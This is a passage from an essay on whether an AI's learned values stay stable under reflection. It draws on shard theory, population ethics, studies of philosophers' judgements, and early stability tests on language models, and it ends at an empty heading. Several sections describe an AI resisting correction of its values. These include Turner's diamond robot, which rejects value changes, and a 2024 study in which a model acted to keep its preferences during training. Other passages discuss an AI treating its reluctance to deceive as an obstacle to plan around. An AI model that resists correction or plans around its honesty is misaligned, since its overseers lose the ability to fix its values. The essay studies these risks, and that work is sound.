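An AI could also gain experience much faster than a person. At the speed Byrnes imagines, 20 years of experience in a week, it would get through the longer German panel's 26 years in about nine days. If the corrected correlation of 0.83 over 12 years kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.16 after 120 years, which this AI would reach in six weeks. The correlation might level off well before then, but no human life is long enough to show it. People have also never been able to rewrite their own drives at will, which may be part of why human values are steady.

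Shard theorists reply that such differences don't settle the question, because someone who understood exactly why people come to care about one another might be able to build the same kind of care into a much stronger mind. The principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton. Shard theorists add that developers don't have to copy the average person. Some people care deeply about animals, which have almost no power over them, and researchers could try to find out what made those people different.

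The reply shows why the human case is worth studying, but an engineer would also need to understand the principles behind caring. Until someone works those out, nobody can say whether the shared genes and the rough equality of power are essential to human caring or incidental.

Humans show that reward and learning sometimes produce good and lasting values. But before an AI is given great power, its training needs to produce such values reliably. Suppose one person in a hundred would do terrible things with unlimited power. In a society of equals, the other 99 can usually stop them. If ten companies each train an all-powerful AI by an independent process with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

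To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, you would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. There may have been 3,000 absolute rulers in history, but not all of them behaved well.

Even identical twins turn out differently because of experience and luck, so AIs trained in the same way might too. Developers could train many and copy the best one, but they would have to choose among agents that had never held the power whose effects they wanted to test.

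## Whether moral reflection settles

The Dutch and German surveys can't show what happens when people try to work out what their values commit them to. Moral philosophers do this for a living, so their record is some of the best evidence on the sceptic's claim that reflection turns small differences in values into large ones.

Moral philosophers usually aim for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles agree with her judgements about particular cases because she has adjusted each to fit the other. Nelson Goodman described the process for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where we give up a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong, but also that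 she should lie to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding. She has to change the principle or the judgement, and she keeps making such changes until her principles and judgements no longer conflict.

Moral reflection could be unstable in three ways. It may never end, because each new case reopens old questions. Two people who start with the same values may end up with different ones. Or it may lead someone to values her earlier self would reject. The first two are less serious, because a person who never stops revising her views could still hold decent ones all her life, and two people who end up with different values could still be good neighbours.

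### An example from population ethics

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows how people who share the same judgements can reach different ethical views without making a mistake. It compares three populations. In A, 1,000 people have an excellent quality of life, scored at 100 each. In A+, the same 1,000 people live as before, and another 1,000 live on an island the first group has never heard of. The islanders score 40 each and are glad to be alive. In B, 2,000 people all score 80.

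Many people find these three judgements plausible:

- A+ is not worse than A, because the only change is that some extra people have lives worth living.
- B is better than A+, because it is more equal and has a higher average.
- B is not better than A, because a bigger population with a lower quality of life is no improvement.

But if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. This step assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one population is better than a second, it is also better than any population the second equals or exceeds in value. It also assumes that we can rank any two populations, because otherwise A+ could be "not worse" than A without being "at least as good".

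Different ethical theories escape the conflict by giving up different judgements.

| What matters | A | A+ | B | Judgement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 100,000 | 140,000 | 160,000 | B is not better than A |
| Average wellbeing | 100 | 70 | 80 | A+ is not worse than A |
| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 70 | 30,000 | 0 | 20,000 | A+ is not worse than A |
| Quality of the best lives | 100 | 100 | 80 | B is better than A+ |

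Each theory has an unwelcome implication. Someone who cares about the total would favor repeating the step from A to B. If each round doubles the population and lowers the score by a fifth, 20 rounds lead to about a billion people with a score just above 1. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. On the average view, a world where everyone is in agony gets better if we add people in slightly less agony. With a critical level of 70, it is better to add one person who suffers at −100 than 18 people who live well at 60, because the first option counts as a loss of 170 points and the second as a loss of 180. Someone who cares only about the best lives would leave the islanders poor forever to spare the first group a small loss.

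Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued for giving up transitivity instead. Someone could then hold that A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A. She would pay a little to move from A+ to B, pay again to move from B to A, and accept a free move back to A+, ending where she started but with less money. In his later work, Parfit preferred the view that some populations can be ranked only imprecisely. This makes all three judgements consistent, but it offers no guidance in many of the largest choices an agent could face.

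All of these positions are coherent, or can be made so with enough care, so we can't use coherence to choose between them. A person who begins with all three judgements will give up whichever one she holds least firmly. If the one she gives up depends on something trivial, such as which case she considered first, two agents with the same starting values could end up wanting very different numbers of people to exist.

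### Whether the order of cases matters

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested how much the order of moral dilemmas affects professional philosophers' judgments. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups several kinds of dilemma. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a man in front of the boxcar. People tended to judge the two actions alike if they saw Push first, but more often judged pushing to be worse if they saw Switch first. The philosophers' answers shifted about as much as those of the comparison groups.

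The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. It was 62% against 29% among people with a PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics. All of them had read the same cases by then. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers were partly choosing principles to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced.

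Jeremy Pierce, a commenter there, objects that moral philosophy ought to work by fitting principles to judgements. Doing so is certainly a large part of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replies that a principle someone reaches this way may well be true. He is concerned that the order of the questions influenced these philosophers even though they would not accept it as a reason to believe anything.

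Quick answers to a questionnaire involve little reflection, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to remove the effect by having people think longer. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made this half wait 15 seconds before answering. This doubled the median time on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98.

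The extra thought made participants less likely to rate Push and Switch alike (39%, compared with 54% without the instructions), but it didn't shrink the order effect. Overall, 24% of participants rated the two cases alike when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or who said they already had a stable opinion, shifted no less with the order than the others.

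Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that research on these wording effects still looks solid, although many related findings in psychology have failed to replicate.

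The 2015 experiment didn't reproduce the effect of order on principles. 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. Only 66 of them were both new to this research and in conditions close to the original experiment, which is too few to show that the earlier result was wrong. So there is good evidence that order changes verdicts and weaker evidence that it changes principles. The sceptic's argument depends more on the effect on principles, because an agent that has adopted a principle applies it to cases it has never seen.

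Other work also suggests that order has a limited effect on moral judgement. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that order changes only judgements of actions people normally accept, and only right after a case in which they reject the action. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) asks how often a person would have judged differently under another order or wording. In one experiment, 88% of people thought it worse to lie to a friend about a used car than to a stranger when they saw the stranger's case first, compared with 66% when they saw the friend's case first. This suggests that order changed the judgement of about 22% of them. Across the effects she collected, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. She also expects judgements about everyday matters to be more stable than judgements about dilemmas that philosophers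 designed to be hard.

That 80% may be too low because Demaree-Cotton's average leaves out experiments that found no effect, or too high because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In real life, several such influences could act at once. If three acted independently and each changed a fifth of judgements, only about half (0.8³) would be unaffected. Demaree-Cotton points out that nobody has tested how they combine.

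Philosophers may also be somewhat less prone to bias in moral judgment than other people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases and found that only one clearly affected expert ethicists, while two clearly affected laypeople. But the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one of the authors accepts that the laypeople's second effect would lose significance after correcting for testing several biases.

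Some of the instability is probably noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 members of the public about six dilemmas and repeated the questions about a week later. In 14% of cases, participants reversed their judgment of whether the agent should act. Most participants came back for a third session, and the changes had generally not lasted. People who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

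Noise is easier to deal with than drift. If a person gives her usual answer 92% of the time, she will reverse herself between two sessions about as often as these participants did. If she answers five times and goes with the majority, she will get her usual answer more than 99% of the time. Taking the majority won't help when she is evenly torn. An AI could also restart from the same state to consider six cases in all 720 possible orders. If the results agreed, it would know that the order was harmless. Otherwise, it would know that its starting values left the question open and that it needed another way to answer it.

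### Reasons to expect agreement

Quintin Pope thinks any system that learns values will come to do something like moral philosophy. For example, someone with ordinary values, such as being nice and not stealing, might have to choose between charities. Her values don't help her much with this choice, so she tries a new principle, classical utilitarianism. But the principle also applies to situations her old values already handled, and it might imply that she should steal from a rich neighbour to pay for malaria nets.

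Pope describes the next step as a negotiation between her old values and the new one. She searches for cases where they clash. Each time, she changes the principle, restricts it to cases like the charity decision, or drops it if neither repair works. Pope thinks this can lead people to refinements such as rule utilitarianism. If he is right, an agent's existing values limit the new ones it adopts, and reflection should enlarge small errors less than the sceptic fears.

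One reader replies that developers would have to build moral philosophy in deliberately. The reader argues that, by default, an agent in a new situation becomes unsure about the facts but not about its values. It would follow whatever its values implied, even if people would call that a bad way to extend them. The reader thinks human moral reasoning depends on instincts for following norms and for pushing back against them. Pope answers that an agent with many learned values will necessarily be unsure how to weigh them and how far they apply. He also doubts that there was much evolutionary pressure towards one style of moral philosophy.

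Even if Pope is right about the process, different agents may not reach the same result. The agent he describes can change a new principle, restrict it, or reject it. Someone who likes maximising total wellbeing but hates the idea of a billion barely happy people could respond in any of these ways, and each would leave her with a different population ethics. Another reader added that an agent's values after philosophical reflection may not look much like the ones it had before.

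Moral realists have a more direct reason to expect agreement. They think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so careful thinkers should converge on them. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories, Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism, coincide. He compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain. Realists can add that many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or self-interest, and that nearly everyone now condemns slavery.

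Philosophers have not yet agreed on a moral theory. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. Virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism each had support from about a third. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards its denial, so philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts to agree on. The survey repeated questions from 2009, but we can't tell from a change in the totals whether good arguments or fashion caused it. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth. Realists can fairly reply that nobody has finished reflecting, but that also means we have no completed cases from which to learn whether moral reflection settles.

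Reflection might even undermine the values it starts from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave him the belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but he no longer has a reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments extend this reasoning to moral values. If natural selection gave us our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, we have no reason to think they match any moral truth. Some philosophers apply the argument only to particular values, such as self-interest, retribution or our preference for our own species.

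An AI could apply the same argument to its care for people, and the case would be more like the pill, because its developers chose the training to produce that care. Dale and Saad point out that such an argument needn't be sound to change an AI's values. As a possible defence, they mention that an agent may do better to reject an argument that attacks a very large part of its beliefs than to rebuild everything around it. But that defence might not stop an argument aimed only at the special importance of humans.

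Another defence is constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people they apply to. Sharon Street thinks morality is like etiquette, whose rules aren't mistaken just because our ancestors could have had other manners. But if so, a different history could have produced different moral facts, so an AI with a different history has less reason to agree with us. Constructivism therefore protects values from the debunking that realism leaves them open to, but it gives up much of the reason realism provides to expect agreement.

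### Idealised reflection

A defender could say that disagreements among actual philosophers matter less than what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Yudkowsky's "Sovereign" AI depends on an idea of this kind. Philosophers have spent decades looking for problems with such ideas.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could have all the relevant information at once. To know how good an Amish life is from the inside, you would have to live it without knowing what other lives are like. A person who had already lived other lives couldn't do that. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still need some way to compare them at the end, and the order in which she remembered them might affect her answer.

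Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why we should obey the person we would be if fully informed. Learning so much would change our character, perhaps until we became someone whose reactions don't matter to us now. That person might find our ordinary pleasures as dull as an adult finds a toddler's games. Her preferences would then show what is good for her, but we would still want those pleasures.

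In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raises a problem for people who think our attitudes create values. We improve a thermometer so that it measures the actual temperature more accurately. Likewise, if there is an independent truth about value, it makes sense to improve the conditions in which we judge it. But if our attitudes create value, why should the attitudes we would have under better conditions count for more than the ones we have now?

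Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), argue that a person could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still have terrible views. If he starts confident that people must occasionally kill at random, he can adjust his other beliefs to fit and reach a coherent position. So the method needs good starting judgements. That gives some support to training kindness into an AI early, but it also means we can't rely on reflection to repair bad training.

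Joe Carlsmith brings many of these worries together in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). We could idealise a person by giving her more facts, more time, more intelligence or better company, in any order, and the resulting versions of her may disagree. If nothing outside her attitudes makes one version the right one, she has to choose which to trust. Carlsmith still thinks their views are worth hearing, and she can treat them as advisers.

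These objections apply most strongly to the hope that idealised reflection gives a single answer, and less to modest improvements in judgment. Hardly anyone thinks a judge decides better when he is drunk or has the facts wrong, and an AI could avoid many such mistakes without knowing what a perfect version of itself would think.

### When different endings are acceptable

The sceptic has to show that reflection leads to bad outcomes, not just different ones. In the population example, everyone in A and everyone in B has a good life. If one AI ended up preferring A and another preferred B, people could live well under either. Hardly anyone would call a billion lives barely worth living a good outcome, or an empty universe, which some negative utilitarians would accept. The sceptic's case therefore depends on whether an AI that starts with decent values could reach outcomes like these through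 reflection, and how likely that is.

The population example shows how an agent could reach one of them. Someone who accepts that A+ is no worse than A, and that B is better than A+, will approve of every step on the way to the billion, even though she would have refused to start if she had seen the end first. So approving each step is not enough. But we can't solve this by allowing only conclusions that an agent would have accepted at the beginning, since a slave owner in 1750 might have agreed to each argument for abolition and still have hated the conclusion.

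In practice, when an argument leads to an awful conclusion, people go back to look for the faulty step. This works only if they still find the conclusion awful by the time they reach it. An agent that replaces its old judgements after every step would compare each population only with the previous one, so the 20th round would look no worse to it than the first. A human thinker usually has friends and critics who haven't accepted every step. An AI that reflects alone would instead need to keep a record of its early judgements and let them count against later ones.

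An AI could also act before its reflection has settled. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, in which each moral theory gets a share of the votes that depends on how plausible the agent finds it. Suppose the total view has 45% of the votes, the average view 30%, and the view that only the best lives matter 25%. In a vote between A and the billion barely happy people, A wins by 55 to 45, although no single theory has a majority. Such an AI could keep reflecting for centuries without doing anything terrible. But if training had given it no theory that cared about people's lives, more debate among its theories would not protect them.

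## Which values survive an agent's own reflection

A philosopher who decides that only average wellbeing matters usually still loves her friends. Her theory changes what she argues for more than what she wants. An AI that could edit its own network might go further and delete the values that didn't fit its conclusions. According to the sceptic's third premise, this kind of reflection turns small errors in an AI's values into large ones. In his diamond story, Alex Turner argues the opposite, that an agent able to rewrite itself will use that ability to keep the values it has.

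### Why an agent would refuse to change

Late in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the robot has a strong attraction to diamonds and several weaker values, and it has begun to understand how training changes it. Turner's argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses between plans mainly by how many diamonds it expects from each.
2. It can foresee that if it came to care less about diamonds, it would make fewer of them.
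3. So it expects fewer diamonds from any plan that would change its values in this way.

Therefore it rejects such plans.

The agent doesn't need a separate wish to stay the same, because it judges every plan by its present values, including plans to alter those values. Turner makes a similar point about self-deception. Someone who likes being with her friends could look for a thought that would convince her she was with them even when she was alone. She doesn't, because she predicts she would end up daydreaming, and she wants their company.

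A machine could also protect its values in ways that people can't. A person can only find out whether a career in politics would corrupt her by pursuing one. Turner's agent can read its own code and training records, save copies of itself, and test a change on a copy first. If the copy cares less about diamonds, the agent drops the change.

One of the argument's three assumptions is that the diamond shard is strong when the agent starts to manage its own values. If the shard influences only a few of the agent's choices, the values behind the other choices will determine what the agent becomes. In the story, training also keeps strengthening a desire for power, and Turner mentions the risk of an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly push the agent to modify itself in a way that gives them control.

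The shard also has to be active while the agent reflects. Turner describes wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If, similarly, only a user in distress triggered an AI's care for people, that care might be inactive while the AI reviewed its own code, and so might not count against a plan to remove it.

Finally, the agent has to recognise a harmful change as harmful. An AI that cared about people would refuse an edit described as "care less about people", but it might accept one that made its concept of a person more precise, without noticing that the new concept left out people with advanced dementia. Turner worries similarly about the robot's picture of itself. The robot may start out thinking it is a body in a room, then learn that it is a program running on many servers. Its wish to be near diamonds may then no longer work as before.

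He lists these as open questions. One is how to connect the diamond shard to the agent's understanding of itself, so that other shards can't remove it. He thinks this is somewhat harder than getting the shard to form and will probably need a better theory of how values develop.

### The values handshake

Even an agent that protects its values has to deal with conflicts among them. Turner's robot has one shard for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them, and the looking shard is active when diamonds are close. The robot might stop to look at the diamonds in front of it and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have acquired the 100 first and come back to look afterwards. Both shards would do better if the robot always dealt with urgent opportunities first.

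Turner calls this kind of agreement a values handshake. The shards active at the time settle on a joint policy that makes some of them better off and none worse off, and the agent rewrites itself to follow that policy everywhere. From then on its values are stable. The diamond-acquiring shards have the most influence, so the AI makes a great many diamonds.

Dividing resources between two values works best when they compete only for materials. Suppose one shard wants diamonds and another wants staples. Turner suggests that some comets may be better for making diamonds and others for making staples, so both shards can gain by dividing the comets accordingly. He also thinks that having more shards helps, because it is more likely that at least one of them wants what the developers wanted. Even a small share appeals to him if it is guaranteed. He would rather have a tenth of the reachable universe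 for certain than a 20% chance of all of it.

A small share isn't guaranteed, though. Turner's robot also has a weak shard for human approval, which is active mainly around the people in its early training. That shard doesn't stop the robot from killing everyone, an outcome that still counts as success in Turner's story. A badly trained AI's care for people could be like that shard, detectable in tests but too weak to affect what happens to anyone.

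### Loud values and quiet doubts

Nate Soares objects that the result of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves conflicts among its values. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some of them could drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Someone who notices this inconsistency in herself might resolve it by deciding to care about distant people as much as she cares about those in front of her. Or she might resolve it by deciding that her horror at killing face to face is a quirk, and that people in front of her deserve no more concern than dots on a map.

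His other example is a woman who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The pleasure is more noticeable than the doubt, but the doubt may still prevail. If it does, developers who judged the strength of her values by her everyday behaviour will have predicted the wrong outcome.

Turner answers that we can understand why the pleasure in mocking loses. It conflicts directly with her kindness and empathy, which are strong and active when she reflects. He thinks loudness still matters, because people usually endorse what they often enjoy. To survive, a shard has to be active in many situations, including reflection, and must not conflict with powerful reflective values. The robot's other shards compete with the diamond shard for energy and materials, but none of them motivates it to reduce the number of diamonds. Even so, Turner calls the objection a legitimate worry.

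His answer is less reassuring for an AI that is supposed to care about people, because training might well give it values that directly conflict with that care. For example, if it learned to want its tasks finished, its concern for a user would interfere with finishing them whenever that concern was a reason to stop.

A commenter on Soares's essay thinks reflection favours the values most closely tied to planning and reflecting, such as a wish to do science or gain power. Someone who wants ice cream whenever she sees it usually treats the urge as a fact about herself and plans around it, perhaps by taking a different route home, rather than concluding that eating ice cream is a moral good. The commenter suspects that many of an AI's safety properties would be urges of this sort. On reflection, the AI might then see its reluctance to deceive people as something to plan around.

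Another commenter replies that reflection is a context like any other, so developers can train an agent in it. They could have the robot think about its own values and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. It would still be unclear how much the diamond shard that grew in the mazes influences the robot's thinking about itself.

I think this is the most practical suggestion in the exchange, but its timing is a problem. Early in the training Turner describes, the robot knows too little to pretend, whereas an agent that can examine its own values probably knows about its training. Rewarding it for the right conclusion strengthens whatever produced that conclusion, which could be a love of diamonds or a talent for writing what the trainers want to read. Developers could start with very simple reflection, if it turns out that the agent can do this before it understands its training.

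### Two ways to measure a value's weight

An invented example shows how much depends on which values are active during reflection. Suppose an AI assistant has two shards, care for people and curiosity, and is about to fix its values permanently. The shards bargain over all the resources it will ever control. Care gets a share *x* and curiosity gets the rest, and they agree on the division that maximises

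*x*ʷ · (1 − *x*)¹⁻ʷ

where *w* is the weight of care. Assume that each shard's satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its resources, and that neither gets anything if they fail to agree. At the maximum, *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *w*. Each shard's share therefore equals its weight.

The developers watch the assistant for a month and find that it makes 70% of its choices out of care and 30% out of curiosity. But most of those choices came up in conversations with users. When the assistant thinks about its own design, it makes only 10% of its choices out of care.

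| Meaning of "weight" | Share for care | Share for curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Influence across all behaviour | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Influence while reflecting | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary tests of behaviour measure the weights in the first row. But *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes the handshake as a deal among the shards active at the time, which suggests that the weights in the second row are the relevant ones.

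People might do very well with a tenth of everything, but care could end up with less. Turner guesses that shares are roughly proportional to strength only above some cutoff. For instance, he expects his own wish to avoid spiders to have little effect on his final values. With a cutoff of 0.15, care would get nothing in the second case. Each shard's share also depends on what it could get without a deal. If curiosity controls the planning and could take half of the resources without a deal, the two shards bargain only over the other half. Care then gets 0.35 of the resources even with a weight of 0.7.

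An agent with foresight might give weight to values that aren't currently active. The assistant knows that it will care about people again as soon as it talks to one, so it could plan for that now, just as someone who shops after lunch still buys food for dinner. But people also use foresight against their later wishes. A smoker who wants to quit may throw away his cigarettes in the morning so that he can't have one at night. The assistant could likewise predict that it would care about people again and decide to get rid of that value first.

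### How many values become few

A bargain leaves an agent's values unchanged, but value systematization replaces them. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose single aim of maximising welfare covers many ordinary moral intuitions.

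The process balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving existing values. People who care far more about simplicity may become utilitarians and accept some strange conclusions. People who care more about preserving their values might only widen their concern from family and friends to a larger circle.

Ngo expects early training to give an AI a mixture of good and bad values, which could merge in several ways. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over humans. Curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might combine into a desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality might instead combine into a wish to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect which was happening.

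He also thinks people who write about shards tend to overlook how badly some shards could do in a negotiation. Someone might value honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to welfare, and start lying whenever it is useful. They may never have considered a plan to stop valuing honesty, which is the sort of plan Turner argues they would reject.

A value left out of the merger could also disappear. If an AI replaces nine of its ten values with a single simple one, the tenth is complicated by comparison, and pressure towards simplicity might remove it. Ngo points out that this pressure can also help. Suppose an AI behaves well only because good behaviour serves some hidden aim. If the aim rarely affects the AI's behaviour, training might simplify the AI by removing the aim and leaving the good behaviour.

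Thane Ruthenis's model in *Value Formation* also explains why an agent would merge its learned tendencies. At some point, training gives the agent a general problem-solver, which can search for a way to reach any goal it receives. Training can't connect the problem-solver directly to the goal the developers intended, because it improves the agent only in small steps. The older tendencies contain useful knowledge, but the problem-solver can't read it directly, so it studies the tendencies by imagining situations and checking which ones activate.

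Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in a forest who hears crunching at night and feels alarmed. She realises that the alarm protects her from ambush by predators, so she starts to look out for strange smells too. Later she sees avoiding ambush as part of avoiding death, and avoiding death as part of something broader. In Ruthenis's model, this continues until one overall goal covers everything.

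In Turner's handshake, a shard that cares about people can oppose a plan that would hurt them. A reader of Ruthenis's essay asked why such a shard would ever support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis answered that it wouldn't, but that in an advanced agent the problem-solver's interpretation of the shard has more power than the shard itself. He imagines an AI that cares about people but doesn't mind if they lose a thumb, and that also has a weaker taste for cruelty. To satisfy both values, the problem-solver decides that tearing off thumbs is fine. Ruthenis admits that this example isn't realistic, but the problem-solver could also overrule care entirely. An AI might dismiss its horror at a plan in the same way that a camper who knows her forest has no predators ignores her alarm at a crunching sound.

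Ruthenis had moved away from this model by the time he commented on Ngo's essay, and his new objection is close to Turner's argument. If an agent values three things for their own sake, it has no reason to rewrite itself to value a fourth thing that happens to explain them. It could use the fourth as a shortcut and check now and then that it was still getting the other three. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the economy for their sake without starting to love the economy. Ruthenis thinks people do come to care about the broader thing, but only because they forget why they were pursuing it, which an ideal agent wouldn't do.

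Ngo replies that the old values are often too vague to preserve. Someone may accept the killing in Switch, reject it in Push, and still think it doesn't matter whether she uses a lever or her hands. Until she settles the conflict, she can't get a definite answer from her rule against killing. Other commenters ask why she couldn't follow whichever feeling is stronger at the time, or keep adding exceptions to her rules as chess experts do.

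I think Ngo's reply is stronger for some values than for others. The concept of a diamond is fairly clear, so an agent can tell quite well whether a change would lead to fewer diamonds. But care for people depends on concepts such as consent, harm and personhood, which are unclear in many cases. When an agent decides how those concepts apply in such cases, it changes its values in ways that its earlier values neither support nor rule out.

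Ruthenis adds that an agent might delete a value that is always outweighed by others, because considering it takes effort and never changes a decision. He imagines a psychopath who wants money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill is never worth the consequences, so he trains himself out of the urge. An AI could remove a weak concern for people for the same reason, and would then lack it in a new situation where it might have changed the AI's decision.

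Ngo gives several reasons to expect machines to systematise their values less than people do. Artificial networks have more capacity than brains, so they probably have less need to simplify. Even people mostly systematise their moral views and not their tastes in food. One commenter doubts that committed utilitarians have systematised their values, and thinks that in many of them a confused verbal part is in conflict with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Ngo agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

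### Early tests on language models

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry et al., 2024) proposes a reason why an agent might start to question its values during ordinary work. Suppose an assistant's goals, from the broadest to the most immediate, are to help the user, to finish her tax return, to find a missing receipt and to search her email. If the email search isn't turning up the receipt, a good planner steps back and tries something else. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that the agent should step back if planning again from one of its broader goals, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. They call this "counterfactual priority change".

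The rule applies to every goal on the list, including the ones that keep the agent safe. Suppose the assistant would give up on helping the user if it thought hard about why it was helping. Planning again from its highest goals would then change its next action, so the rule requires it to do so. Its good behaviour had lasted only because it hadn't reconsidered, and becoming a better planner made it reconsider. The danger therefore arises only if the agent more or less follows the rule and would change its highest goals on examination. Lucassen and colleagues tested language models for each of these conditions.

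To test for the first, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted each solution at regular points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became much more likely to say yes just before it actually switched, roughly as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

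In this test, different wordings of the question gave noticeably different answers, and Lucassen and colleagues had no good way to choose between them. They also say they used only equations that can't be factored, yet both solutions they print contain equations that the model had already factored correctly, so in those cases the model wasn't abandoning a method that had failed.

For the second test, they asked the same two models which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion, for every pair in a set of six cards. They looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 also said yes every time they asked whether it wanted to remove a cycle, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always say yes.

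Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences after examining them. They aren't sure how to interpret GPT-4's smaller number of cycles, since more capable models might be moving toward preferences that are both stable and open to correction, or toward resisting correction.

The test doesn't show which preferences would survive. A model can remove a cycle among three cards by reversing any one of the three comparisons, and each choice leaves a different card as the favourite. GPT-4 only had to say whether to remove a cycle, so its answers are evidence that it favours consistency when asked, but not that it would settle on any particular values. Preferences among cards are also only a means to winning a game, so a model could make them consistent without changing anything it values for its own sake.

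Another experiment tested how well models adapt their plans in a game with three levers whose average payouts were 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three versions of GPT-4 consistently beat the others, and Lucassen and colleagues saw no obvious trend with scale. Their two main results compare only two models, both now several generations old, and they call the results very preliminary.

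### Protecting the wrong values

In a 2024 study, a language model acted to keep its existing preferences while its developers were training it to have different ones. So an AI may resist changes to its values well before it can rewrite its own code.

Whether this is good depends on the values, because Turner's argument applies equally to values nobody wanted. Suppose an AI has learned to care about its users' smiles when its developers meant it to care about their welfare. It rejects a correction because it can foresee that the change would lead to fewer smiles. Like the diamond robot, it can save copies of itself, test changes and undo the ones it dislikes. Turner suggests that developers who trust an AI's values, but fear it has overlooked a threat to those values, could tell it about the threat. The same warning would also help an AI that cared about smiles to keep that value.

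## Updating values or fixing them as the agent learns

An AI that protects its values will protect any mistakes in them too. Its developers could instead keep using reward to correct those values for as long as the AI runs, but the reward function also contains mistakes.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes two kinds of learning that happen at the same time in a brain-like AGI. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, your picture of the world changes but your desires stay the same. If you try a new hobby and love it, you acquire a desire to do it again. Byrnes thinks an AI would get nothing important done without learning about the world, so developers have to leave that on. They could switch off the learning that changes desires, or restrict it to certain situations.

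"Over-sculpting" is his term for letting those updates run until the AI's desires match the reward function too well. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the AI may come to favour kidnapping the raters' families to get perfect ratings. "Under-sculpting" means preventing updates that the AI's desires needed. Its desires then depend on accidents of its early training, and nothing adjusts them when its concepts change.

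### The two dilemmas

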